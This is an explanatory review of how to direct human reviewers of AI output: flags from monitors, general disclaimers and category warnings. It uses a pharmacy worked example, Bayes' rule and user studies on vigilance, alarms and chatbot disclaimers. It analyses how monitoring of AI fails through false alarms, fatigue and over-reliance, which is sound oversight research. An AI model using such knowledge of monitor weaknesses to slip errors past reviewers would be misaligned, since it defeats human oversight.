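# Directing Human Reviewers of AI: Flags on Specific Outputs Compared with General Warnings

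## Flags, general warnings and the arithmetic of limited attention

Human oversight of an AI system means people examine what the system writes or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Organisations use it for AI that drafts text, writes software, answers customers and carries out tasks on a computer. These systems can produce far more than people can read, so reviewers need guidance on which outputs to check. A flag can mark a particular output, or a general warning can describe what the system tends to get wrong and leave reviewers to decide where it applies.

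Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI to write 10,000 answers a day to customers' questions, and its staff have time to check 200 of them. A *flag* marks one particular output, action or message as possibly faulty or harmful. For example, a red label might mark a single answer about mixing two painkillers. A *general warning*, such as "this assistant can make mistakes," is about the system as a whole. It remains a general warning even if it is printed under every answer, because it doesn't distinguish any answer from the others. A *category warning* falls between the two. It names a kind of case on which the system often fails, such as "this assistant often gets children's doses wrong," and leaves the staff to find the answers that fit.

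A flag can come from the AI that gave the answer, which makes it a *self-report*, or from a *monitor*, a separate program or model that examines another system's outputs or actions. General warnings mostly come from the developer, who puts them in the interface or the documentation, and category warnings mostly come from the developer's tests. These roles overlap, though. An AI can warn customers that it is bad at dosage arithmetic, and a developer may find where a new category warning belongs by sorting a monitor's log by subject.

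### Why most flags on rare faults are false

The value of a flag depends on four quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are bad. The *hit rate* is the share of bad items that are flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that are flagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad. People who build monitors tend to report hit rates and false-alarm rates, which they can measure on any labelled test set. A reviewer working through flags cares about precision, because it determines how often checking a flagged item will find a bad one.

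Bayes' rule connects the four. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the number of bad items that are flagged, and the denominator is the number of all items that are flagged. When bad items are rare, *b* is tiny and (1 − *b*) is close to one, so most flagged items are false alarms unless *f* is also tiny.

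In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson examined how the rarity of break-ins affects software that searches a network's logs for them. He begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson admits that this answer surprised him too. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

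Axelsson considers a network with a few dozen users that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two intrusions daily, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector with a perfect hit rate and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records reaches a precision of 66%. Lowering the hit rate to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even if the detector misses nothing. He concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such a system much more than the hit rate does.

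The formula also gives the chance that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. On Axelsson's network, that chance stays close to 100% whatever the hit rate, because problems are so rare. A vendor could therefore quote that number for a detector that hardly works.

Now suppose 10 of the pharmacy's 10,000 answers are bad, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 8 bad answers and 200 good ones, so its precision is 3.8%. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it flags the same 8 bad answers and 999 good ones, and its precision falls to 0.8%. Even a 100% hit rate would then raise precision only to 1%.

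This problem doesn't show up in test sets, because the people who build them fill them with bad cases. On a set where half the answers are bad, the monitor with the 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 89%. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid scores that depend on the share of harmful cases, because misuse is rare in practice but common in misuse benchmarks. They report the hit rate with the false-alarm rate held below 10%, reasoning that whoever deploys a monitor has a fixed budget for false alarms. A budget is the right idea, but it has to be based on the number of reviewers available. In the pharmacy, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean a thousand false alarms a day for staff who can open 200 answers.

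### Two hundred checks

For the moment, give the pharmacy a perfect reviewer, who recognises every bad answer on opening it. The only question is then which 200 answers to open. Suppose that 500 of the day's answers concern children's doses and that 8 of the 10 bad ones are among them. If the reviewer picks at random within whatever pile the guidance leaves, the expected results are these:

| What guides the reviewer | Answers in the pile | Bad ones in the pile | Bad ones found |
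|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a general warning | 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Category warning (children's doses) | 500 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Flags, 2% false-alarm rate | 208 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Flags, 10% false-alarm rate | 1,007 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Flags, 10% false-alarm rate, inside the category only | 56 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

A general warning does nothing for a perfect reviewer, who already reads as carefully as possible and learns nothing from it about which answer to open first. Any benefit must therefore come from changing how imperfect reviewers behave.

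The two rows of flags differ by more than most readers would expect from their false-alarm rates. When there are more flags than checks, the expected catch is the number of checks multiplied by precision, and the hit rate has little effect. Below a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%, the reviewer can open every flagged answer, and the hit rate then limits the expected catch to 8.

Flags and the category warning tie when the flags' false-alarm rate is about 4.9%, because a category warning, applied strictly, is a crude monitor. Treating every answer about children's doses as suspect catches 8 of 10 bad answers, a hit rate of 80%, and casts suspicion on 492 of 9,990 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. A monitor with the same hit rate is therefore worth having only if its false-alarm rate is lower. The comparison slightly favors the category warning because it assumes that picking out the 500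 answers takes no effort. That is reasonable if software can sort answers by subject, but not if a person has to read them to find out what they are about.

The 10% row reflects the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the monitor. Most monitors score each item and flag those above a threshold, which the operator can move. Under the usual textbook assumption that the scores of good and bad items follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an 80% hit rate at 10% false alarms could instead run at 2% false alarms with a hit rate of about 53%. It would then miss nearly half of the bad answers, but the reviewer would find 5.1 of them a day instead of 1.6. The right threshold therefore depends partly on the size of the review team.

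The last row of the table combines flags with the general warning. The monitor that was nearly worthless across all answers becomes useful inside the warned category, where 1.6% of answers are bad instead of 0.1%. It flags about 56 answers there, 6.4 of them bad, and reading them uses little more than a quarter of the day's checks. Using the other 144 checks on unflagged answers about children's doses would bring the total number of bad answers caught to about 6.9. A good monitor gains much less from the warning. With a 2% false-alarm rate, reading the flagged answers in the category first and other flagged answers afterwards raises the number caught only from 7.7 to 7.9.

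All of this assumes that the monitor's errors are independent of the category, which may well be false. If the AI gets children's doses wrong because the arithmetic is awkward, a monitor built from a similar model may miss those errors for the same reason. If the monitor's hit rate inside the category were 40%, the flagged pile would hold 3.2 bad answers. Reviewers would find the same number using the category warning alone, but they would need far more checks.

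### Reviewers who tire

Real reviewers miss some faults even in the items they open. The fraction they miss varies with time, the number of false alarms and how easily a person can check. If it were the same under every method, each number in the table would shrink but the ranking would stand. Flags with a 2% false-alarm rate would fall behind the category warning only if reviewers using the flags recognised the bad answers they opened at less than about 42% of the rate of reviewers using the warning.

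*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might miss a fault. The reviewer may have low *sensitivity*, meaning they struggle to tell bad items from good ones, or a strict *criterion*, meaning they can see the difference but want strong evidence before calling anything bad.

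People get worse at detecting targets over time, even when there are no false alarms. In laboratory studies from 1948 onward, Mackworth had people watch for brief targets and found that they caught fewer as the session went on. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on it. According to the summary in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. The pharmacy's random checker, who sees one bad answer every five days, has a very monotonous task of this kind.

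Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the decline in vigilance among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation among the field's central open problems. A falling detection rate is consistent with both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, and participants in the common tasks raise too few false alarms to separate the two reliably (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). Some researchers, whose work is reviewed in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, think that much of the decline is a strategic shift of criterion that depends on motivation and effort. If they are right, a general warning might still help, because a reminder can plausibly change how ready people are to suspect an item, though it seems unlikely to restore lost sensitivity.

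Any such effect may be short-lived. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with silent defects planted in some of the work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure conveys the same information as a general warning, that the system makes mistakes, but more vividly. The counts are small and the study treats the effect as suggestive, but extra care that fades after one correct result would be of little use to someone reading 200 answers.

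Flags also wear people down through *alert fatigue*, the decline in a person's response to alerts after many of them, especially many false ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives three measures of fatigue for teams that investigate computer security alerts: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts mistake for attacks, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. By its definition, fatigue sets in when any of these passes a limit suited to the site. In one large centre, it reports, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

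Drawing on research in power stations and mills, Axelsson thought that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore every alarm if most were false, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. He had no experiments from computer security to go on, and laboratory studies of alarms have had less uniform results.

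### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People can trust an alarm system in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is relaxing when it is silent. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which students used a warning light to help them sort items in a simulated production plant. He developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which analyses how a rational operator would respond. Compliance should depend only on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, while reliance should depend only on how often silence is right, and therefore on misses. On this account, a monitor that raises many false alarms should make people slow to open flagged answers but leave them as relaxed as before about unflagged ones.

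Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested that prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

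As expected from the theory, misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm reacted to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect one (0.41 seconds). False alarms affected more than compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to react to a true alarm, and they told failures from normal readings less well than students with no alarm at all. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group on trials where the alarm was silent and nothing was wrong. They kept watching the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could have trusted its silence completely. The groups were small, about eight students each, and both faulty alarms were far worse than any an engineer would release, but the same asymmetry has appeared again under milder conditions.

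In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. Red cues were right 75% of the time for some students and 95% for others, while green cues were right 90% of the time for both groups. The students in the 75% group showed no reliance, meaning that a green cue did not make them readier to call an image safe. Varying the accuracy of green cues did not change compliance with red ones. Both kinds of cue were equally visible and every trial ended with feedback, so the common explanation that people notice false alarms more than misses does not fit well. In every condition the students would have done better by obeying the cues blindly, so we should not assume that a person's judgement always improves the result.

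Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes contrary evidence from an experiment by Gérard and Manzey. Compliance with alarms fell by about a quarter only when their precision dropped from 90% to 70%, but reliance on silence fell by as much when its accuracy dropped from 98% to 93%. Participants tolerated false alarms fairly well but reacted badly to a few misses. The relative harm of the two errors probably depends on how serious a miss feels and on what else the person has to do.

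*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 people in all, on how people respond to alarms whose precision ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When participants could not check an alarm and precision was 0.5 or less, most of them left a substantial number of alarms unanswered, roughly as Axelsson had feared. Some people match probabilities, answering about 30% of alarms if about 30% are true, although answering all or none would serve them better. The effect shrank dramatically when participants could check the alarm against other data, and it stayed small even when checking took more effort. Participants ignored alarms again when they had other work to do at the same time. People can also respond to warnings they should ignore, as the students in Meyer's 2001 experiment did when they kept responding to worthless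 warnings until the end.

Experiments that let people check alarms against other data are closer to the work of reviewing AI outputs, because checking is the reviewer's job. In those experiments, people mostly respond to a doubtful alarm by checking it. Schuler pooled 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once and found that as precision rises, people check less and comply blindly more often, with blind compliance overtaking checking at a precision of about 70%. That figure is rough, because only three of the studies supplied data on checking alarms. If the pattern holds, reviewers in the pharmacy would check every flag properly, since even the better monitor's precision is 3.8%. But that is well below the lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tested, and their sessions did not last for months. We therefore can't assume that reviewers will read the two hundredth flag of the day, after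 190 false ones, as carefully as the first.

A reviewer who opens only flagged answers relies completely on the monitor to catch the bad ones, even if the reviewer distrusts it, and the two bad answers that the monitor misses each day go out to customers. This can lead to *over-reliance*, the acceptance of an AI's output when it is wrong, on a scale that no one at the pharmacy notices. Spot checks are a weak remedy. If the pharmacy moved 20 of its 200 daily checks to unflagged answers, it would find one of the monitor's misses about once in 245 days.

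Adding more flags won't solve the problem either if reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a system that pauses an AI agent's risky actions for a person to approve, where each request drains some attention and makes rubber-stamping more likely. In the model, sending more actions for review can let more harm through, and the safest policy sends fewer than all of them. The result is calculated from an assumed pattern of fatigue, without human subjects, so the pharmacy can't use it to work out how many answers its own staff should review. But the result does imply that 200 answers a day, the most the staff can open, is probably more than they should be asked to open.

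## Disclaimers, highlighted text and descriptions of known failures in AI advice

Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice is also its reviewer. They have to decide whether to believe the answer, but they don't need help choosing which output to review because they have only one. Companies mostly offer a general warning, a fixed line near the answer. Researchers have also tried flags on doubtful words and category warnings about the kinds of question that a model gets wrong.

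Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a general warning with flags in a single experiment. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered on their own first, then saw advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right at either stage. Half of the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong by design.

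Each person saw one of four versions of the advice. The *plain* version recommended an answer and argued for it. The *disclaimer* version added a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full context. The *highlighted* version marked words in strong red if the model was uncertain of them and in light pink if it was slightly uncertain. The *implicit* version gave the argument without stating the answer, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

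Bo and colleagues counted only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, since only then did the person have to choose between the two. Let *R* be the share of right advice that people followed and *S* the share of wrong advice that they rejected. Over-reliance shows up as a low *S*, and the opposite error, under-reliance, as a low *R*. The *appropriate reliance ratio* divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice:

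$$\text{ratio} = \frac{R}{1-S}$$

At a ratio of 1, people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. In the estimation task, where people can move part of the way towards the advice, the researchers used the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The measure is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The analysis used several definitions of following the advice, from any movement toward it to nearly complete adoption. Advice counted as right in this task if it was closer to the truth than the person's own guess.

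Each cell below gives *R*, *S* and the ratio, in that order. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice (p below .05).

| What counts as following | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlighted | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: switched to the advised answer | 0.66 / 0.44 / 1.17 | 0.71 / 0.56 / 1.62* | 0.52 / 0.62* / 1.35 | 0.58 / 0.63* / 1.54 |
| Estimation: moved at all | 0.91 / 0.15 / 1.07 | 0.91 / 0.22 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 0.23 / 1.20 | 0.67* / 0.43* / 1.18 |
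| Estimation: moved more than halfway | 0.80 / 0.39 / 1.32 | 0.74 / 0.47 / 1.38 | 0.80 / 0.42 / 1.37 | 0.45 / 0.55* / 1.01 |
| Estimation: moved nearly all the way | 0.47 / 0.68 / 1.45 | 0.39 / 0.79* / 1.91 | 0.30* / 0.77 / 1.34 | 0.34 / 0.67 / 1.03 |

The disclaimer was the only treatment that significantly improved the ratio, and it did so only on the reasoning questions.

### Why the disclaimer came out ahead

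With plain advice on the reasoning questions, people followed 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With highlighting, they followed less of the wrong advice (38%) but also less of the right advice (52%). Implicit answers had much the same effect. With the disclaimer, people followed less of the wrong advice (44%) and slightly more of the right advice (71%).

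The ratio can mislead on its own because it also tends to rise when people simply become more cautious. In the estimation task, the plain-advice group's ratio rises from 1.07 to 1.45 as the definition of following gets stricter, although the answers are the same. The gap between the two rates of following is a useful second check. On the reasoning questions, it was 10 percentage points with plain advice, 14 with highlighting, 21 with implicit answers and 27 with the disclaimer. In signal detection terms, highlighting seems mostly to have made people's criterion stricter, while the disclaimer seems to have improved their sensitivity. The disclaimer's effect is surprising because a fixed sentence contains no information about which advice is wrong.

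Bo and colleagues explain this result in terms of effort. They argue that the disclaimer took almost no time to read but added just enough friction to interrupt people's habit of deferring to the chatbot. Highlighted and implicit advice took significantly longer to use, and some people may have decided it wasn't worth the effort. On this account, the disclaimer worked by prompting people to return to the question, where they could find the error themselves.

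This would also help explain why it did less for the jars. People who doubt an argument about a reasoning question can reread it and look for the flaw, but if they doubt that a jar holds 500 chickpeas, they have little to check the number against except another guess. The estimation advice was also longer and more detailed, which Bo and colleagues think led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it.

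The result is fragile, though. Neither half of the ratio changed significantly alone (p = .2 for *R* and .05 for *S*). The table contains twelve comparisons of the ratio, so one of them could plausibly reach p = .04 by chance. The reasoning task had only two questions, so a quirk of either could have affected the result a lot. People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, advice raised accuracy from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right.

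The experiment also tested the disclaimer only while it was new to participants. Half of them finished in under ten minutes, having seen the sentence at most four times, whereas regular chatbot users see the same line for months. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last.

The researchers also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the reasoning questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one. Within individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting. With the disclaimer, people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice, as one would want. People also rated highlighted advice significantly lower than plain advice for accuracy, helpfulness and the confidence it gave them.

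### What a highlighted word marks

The highlights may have been poor flags, so this doesn't show that general warnings beat flags. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Bo and colleagues highlighted a token in pink if the model had given it less than about a 61% chance (a log probability below −0.5), and in red if the model had given it less than about a 37% chance (a log probability below −1).

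A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain about a fact, or that several phrasings would work equally well. If a sentence could start with "however," "but" or "still," each of them may get a low probability even though no fact is in doubt. A high probability for a wrong word is more dangerous. In the pharmacy from the previous section, a model might give "four" a 95% chance in "every four hours" when the right interval is six. Once a model has given a wrong answer, the words that support it may also get high probabilities.

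The colour also doesn't help anyone tell a bad answer from a good one if both contain some red words, as fluent text usually would under this rule. It then works mainly as a general warning that is harder to read. The participants knew only that red meant "uncertain," not how the researchers had chosen the words, so they couldn't discount the harmless cases. The experiment is a fair test of the most common kind of highlight, which is also the easiest to produce, but not of flags in general. Bo and colleagues note that even token highlights reduced over-reliance in earlier work on information search.

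*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlights with 30 programmers who used an AI that suggests code. The suggestions had either no highlights, highlights on the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, or highlights on the tokens that a second model expected a programmer to change. Highlighting the expected changes led to faster work and more targeted edits. These highlights are closer to what a reviewer wants to know because they predict what the reviewer would do with the text. The programmers also asked for explanations of the highlights and control over the threshold.

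In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular chatbot users to prepare a long AI-written text for a teammate, with only five checks allowed. Each participant did this twice, with different texts. In one trial, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high estimated support. In the other, the researchers' system ranked particular doubtful details by priority and explained what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Both versions used the same signals from the model's text generation. The researchers had trained a program to convert these signals into estimates of whether a statement was supported.

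People wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors when they had the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had the ranked details. With the ranked details, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate. So even signals based on token probabilities can guide people well if someone calibrates them first and attaches them to a specific claim. The two versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the ranking, the finer detail or the explanations.

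The better flags did not clearly produce better judgements. People judged the checked items correctly 72.5% of the time with the ranked details and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not significant in so small a group. Because hardly any checks were wasted, someone who called every checked passage wrong should have been right about 97% of the time. The participants apparently overruled many correct flags, much as Wiczorek and colleagues' students did worse than they would have by always following their cues. The wasted-check figures also depend on how common errors are, and Mei and colleagues chose texts that were neither nearly flawless nor full of mistakes.

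Six of the 18 participants worried that working through marked details broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, which is what alarm researchers call reliance.

Some wrong AI answers contain visible signs of error, such as self-contradiction, without anyone adding a flag. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual and similar objective questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether its answers were right, whether they came with an explanation and whether they included clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with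 no explanation. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. A contradiction works like a flag on a specific error, while a source makes an answer easier to check without showing where an error is. The finding about contradictions is based on only three explanations, so it is less certain than the number of participants might suggest.

### Telling people where the AI fails

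Developers often know that a model is weak on certain kinds of input long before they can fix it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether telling users about these weaknesses helps. They gave 225 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers one of three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and naming birds. Some people worked alone. Others saw an AI's answer with each item and were told that the AI was 90% accurate. A third group saw the AI's answers and statements about its known weaknesses, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance."

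The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could set its errors exactly. Each person labelled 30 items. The AI made one mistake in total across 20 of these. The other ten came from two weak categories of five items each, and the AI got three wrong in one category and four wrong in the other. For the reviews, the weak categories were texts of fewer than 50 words and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

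These statements have the content of category warnings, but people received them as flags. They appeared only on the ten items concerned, so nobody had to remember the warning or count exclamation marks to see where it applied. They were also very good flags, covering seven of the AI's eight mistakes (a hit rate of 88%) with a precision of 70%. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how well people would do if they read the same sentences in a manual.

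The effect on accuracy depended on the task:

- **Fake reviews.** People with the AI and the statements did better than people working alone, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points. People with the AI but no statements did not significantly beat those working alone. Every group scored below the AI's own 73%.
- **Satellite images.** The groups did not differ. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answers noticed most of its mistakes without being told.
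- **Birds.** People with the AI and the statements again beat people working alone, this time by between 0 and 16 points. They also scored higher than the AI did by itself.

The statements did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the tasks, compared with giving people the AI alone. They did so on one subset, the woodpeckers. People working without the AI could tell a red-bellied woodpecker from a red-headed one. Those who saw the AI's answers deferred to it and did much worse, and adding the statements brought accuracy back up. The researchers had hoped for this effect, in which people correct the AI failures they have been told about.

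It didn't happen with the reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so a person could have reversed the AI's answer on all ten marked reviews and been right on seven. To see this, readers had to work out for themselves that if the AI was "20% accurate," the opposite answer was 80% likely to be right. The statements about birds named two species that the AI confused, so people were given the alternative answer.

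A second effect, which surprised the researchers, was that people who saw the statements appeared to trust the AI more on the 20 items without one. Cabrera and colleagues consider this the more consistent of the two effects and suggest that an AI seems more dependable once its errors fall into known groups. The evidence is weaker than this implies, because the significant differences on unmarked items are between people with and without the AI. On the unmarked bird items, they found no significant difference between people who had the statements and people who had the AI alone. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change either.

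If the effect is real, it helped in this experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the unmarked items. Outside the laboratory, developers can describe only the weaknesses they have found, so users who took the absence of a statement to mean that the AI was right would be most exposed to failures that nobody has discovered yet.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to false information from AI, describes such statements as improving error checking and appropriate reliance across all three tasks. This overstates the results. The review's more careful point, that targeted information looks promising but has little evidence behind it, seems about right.

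### Teaching the rules beforehand

People usually get category warnings in training or documentation and then have to recall them at the right moment. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared teaching people rules in advance with showing the same rules on the items where they apply.

They also automated the writing of the rules. Their program starts with records of how people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. It looks for groups of similar items on which people make the wrong choice about the AI. For a group *N*, the gain from a rule is

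$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\text{loss}_i(\text{what people do now}) - \text{loss}_i(\text{what the rule recommends})\right]$$

where the loss is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. A language model then describes each group in words, and the program improves the description by finding items that fit the words but not the group, or the reverse. This selects for something different from an ordinary list of weaknesses. If an AI fails on blurred images and everyone already ignores it there, a rule about blurred images has no gain. A rule can also direct people towards the AI in places where they wrongly distrust it.

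Each lesson began with an example, which the learner answered with the AI's help before finding out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then read the rule for that kind of item, saw how accurate people and the AI were on it, and could browse more examples. Lessons that began with a wrong answer were repeated at the end. In earlier work by part of the same team, learners had to describe the groups of items themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards.

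The researchers tested the method on blurred road photographs, in which people had to say whether there was a traffic light, and on multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. There were 50 people in each arm of the traffic-light study, with 20 photographs for each condition they worked under. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
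|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, rules shown on items | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, both | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant gain on either task over using the AI without lessons or rules. People also took about 6 seconds per photograph instead of 8. Showing the rules on the items raised accuracy almost as much, but not significantly, and doing both was no better than doing either alone. The differences among the three are small enough to be noise, so the study doesn't show whether it is better to teach a category warning or to attach it to the item.

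Everyone in the study first saw a card about the AI. For the traffic lights, it listed the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy in several categories, such as 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 90% for those with more than five. The people without lessons had therefore read a general statement and several category warnings, yet they did no better with the AI than people did alone. The lessons added practice, feedback and rules about what to do. People given a simpler course, with practice and feedback on groups chosen by another method but no descriptions of those groups, reached 80.4%, which was not a significant gain. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules mattered and not just familiarity with the task, but 80.4% is not far from 82.6%, given the margins of error.

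On the exam questions, lessons made no difference. People who only saw the rules on the items took 6 seconds longer per question and did 5 points worse, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers point out that the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and that its one-sentence explanations sometimes stated that it couldn't find a clear answer. People who follow such an AI on nearly every question are already close to the best they can do, and they can take its stated doubts into account.

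A category warning probably helps only if people can do about as well as the AI or better on at least some of the items where it fails, and aren't already correcting it. Of these tasks, only the woodpeckers and the traffic lights met both conditions. On the satellite images, people didn't need a warning to correct the AI, and on the fake reviews and the exam questions, they often had no better answer than the AI's. In the pharmacy example, a warning about children's doses will therefore help a pharmacist more than a customer.

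### The standard chatbot warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning, which people see most often and which none of the experiments above used. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students read three short cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. For each case, they chose a diagnosis, read an argument for the other one, presented as ChatGPT's, and could then change their answer. Half of the students also saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." displayed prominently.

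The warning made no measurable difference to how often students changed their diagnosis, which they did in 15.9% of cases with it and 15.3% without it. The estimate is imprecise, and the warning could plausibly have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students who kept their diagnosis were somewhat more likely to explain their disagreement if they had seen the warning (60% against 51%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

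These students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people give to advice in earlier research, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce, as Kıyak and colleagues also conclude. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw plain advice followed more than half of the wrong recommendations, so there was much more trust to reduce. The two studies are compatible if general warnings help only people who would otherwise trust the AI too much. The medical study also couldn't have detected better judgement, because both diagnoses were defensible and changing one's mind was neither right nor wrong.

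Errors in AI advice can still mislead people after longer instruction. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Its suggestions contained serious planted errors for some physicians and none for the others. About 70% consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

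*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that a disclaimer can make people more confident in an AI, because some people read an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI with disclaimers in various positions or with none. The argument rests on written comments from a few participants. In the ratings, the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who had seen a banner at the top, so the question evidently didn't measure what it was meant to. The idea is plausible, but the behavioural evidence from the reasoning questions suggests the opposite, because the disclaimer was the only treatment there that brought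 confidence closer to accuracy.

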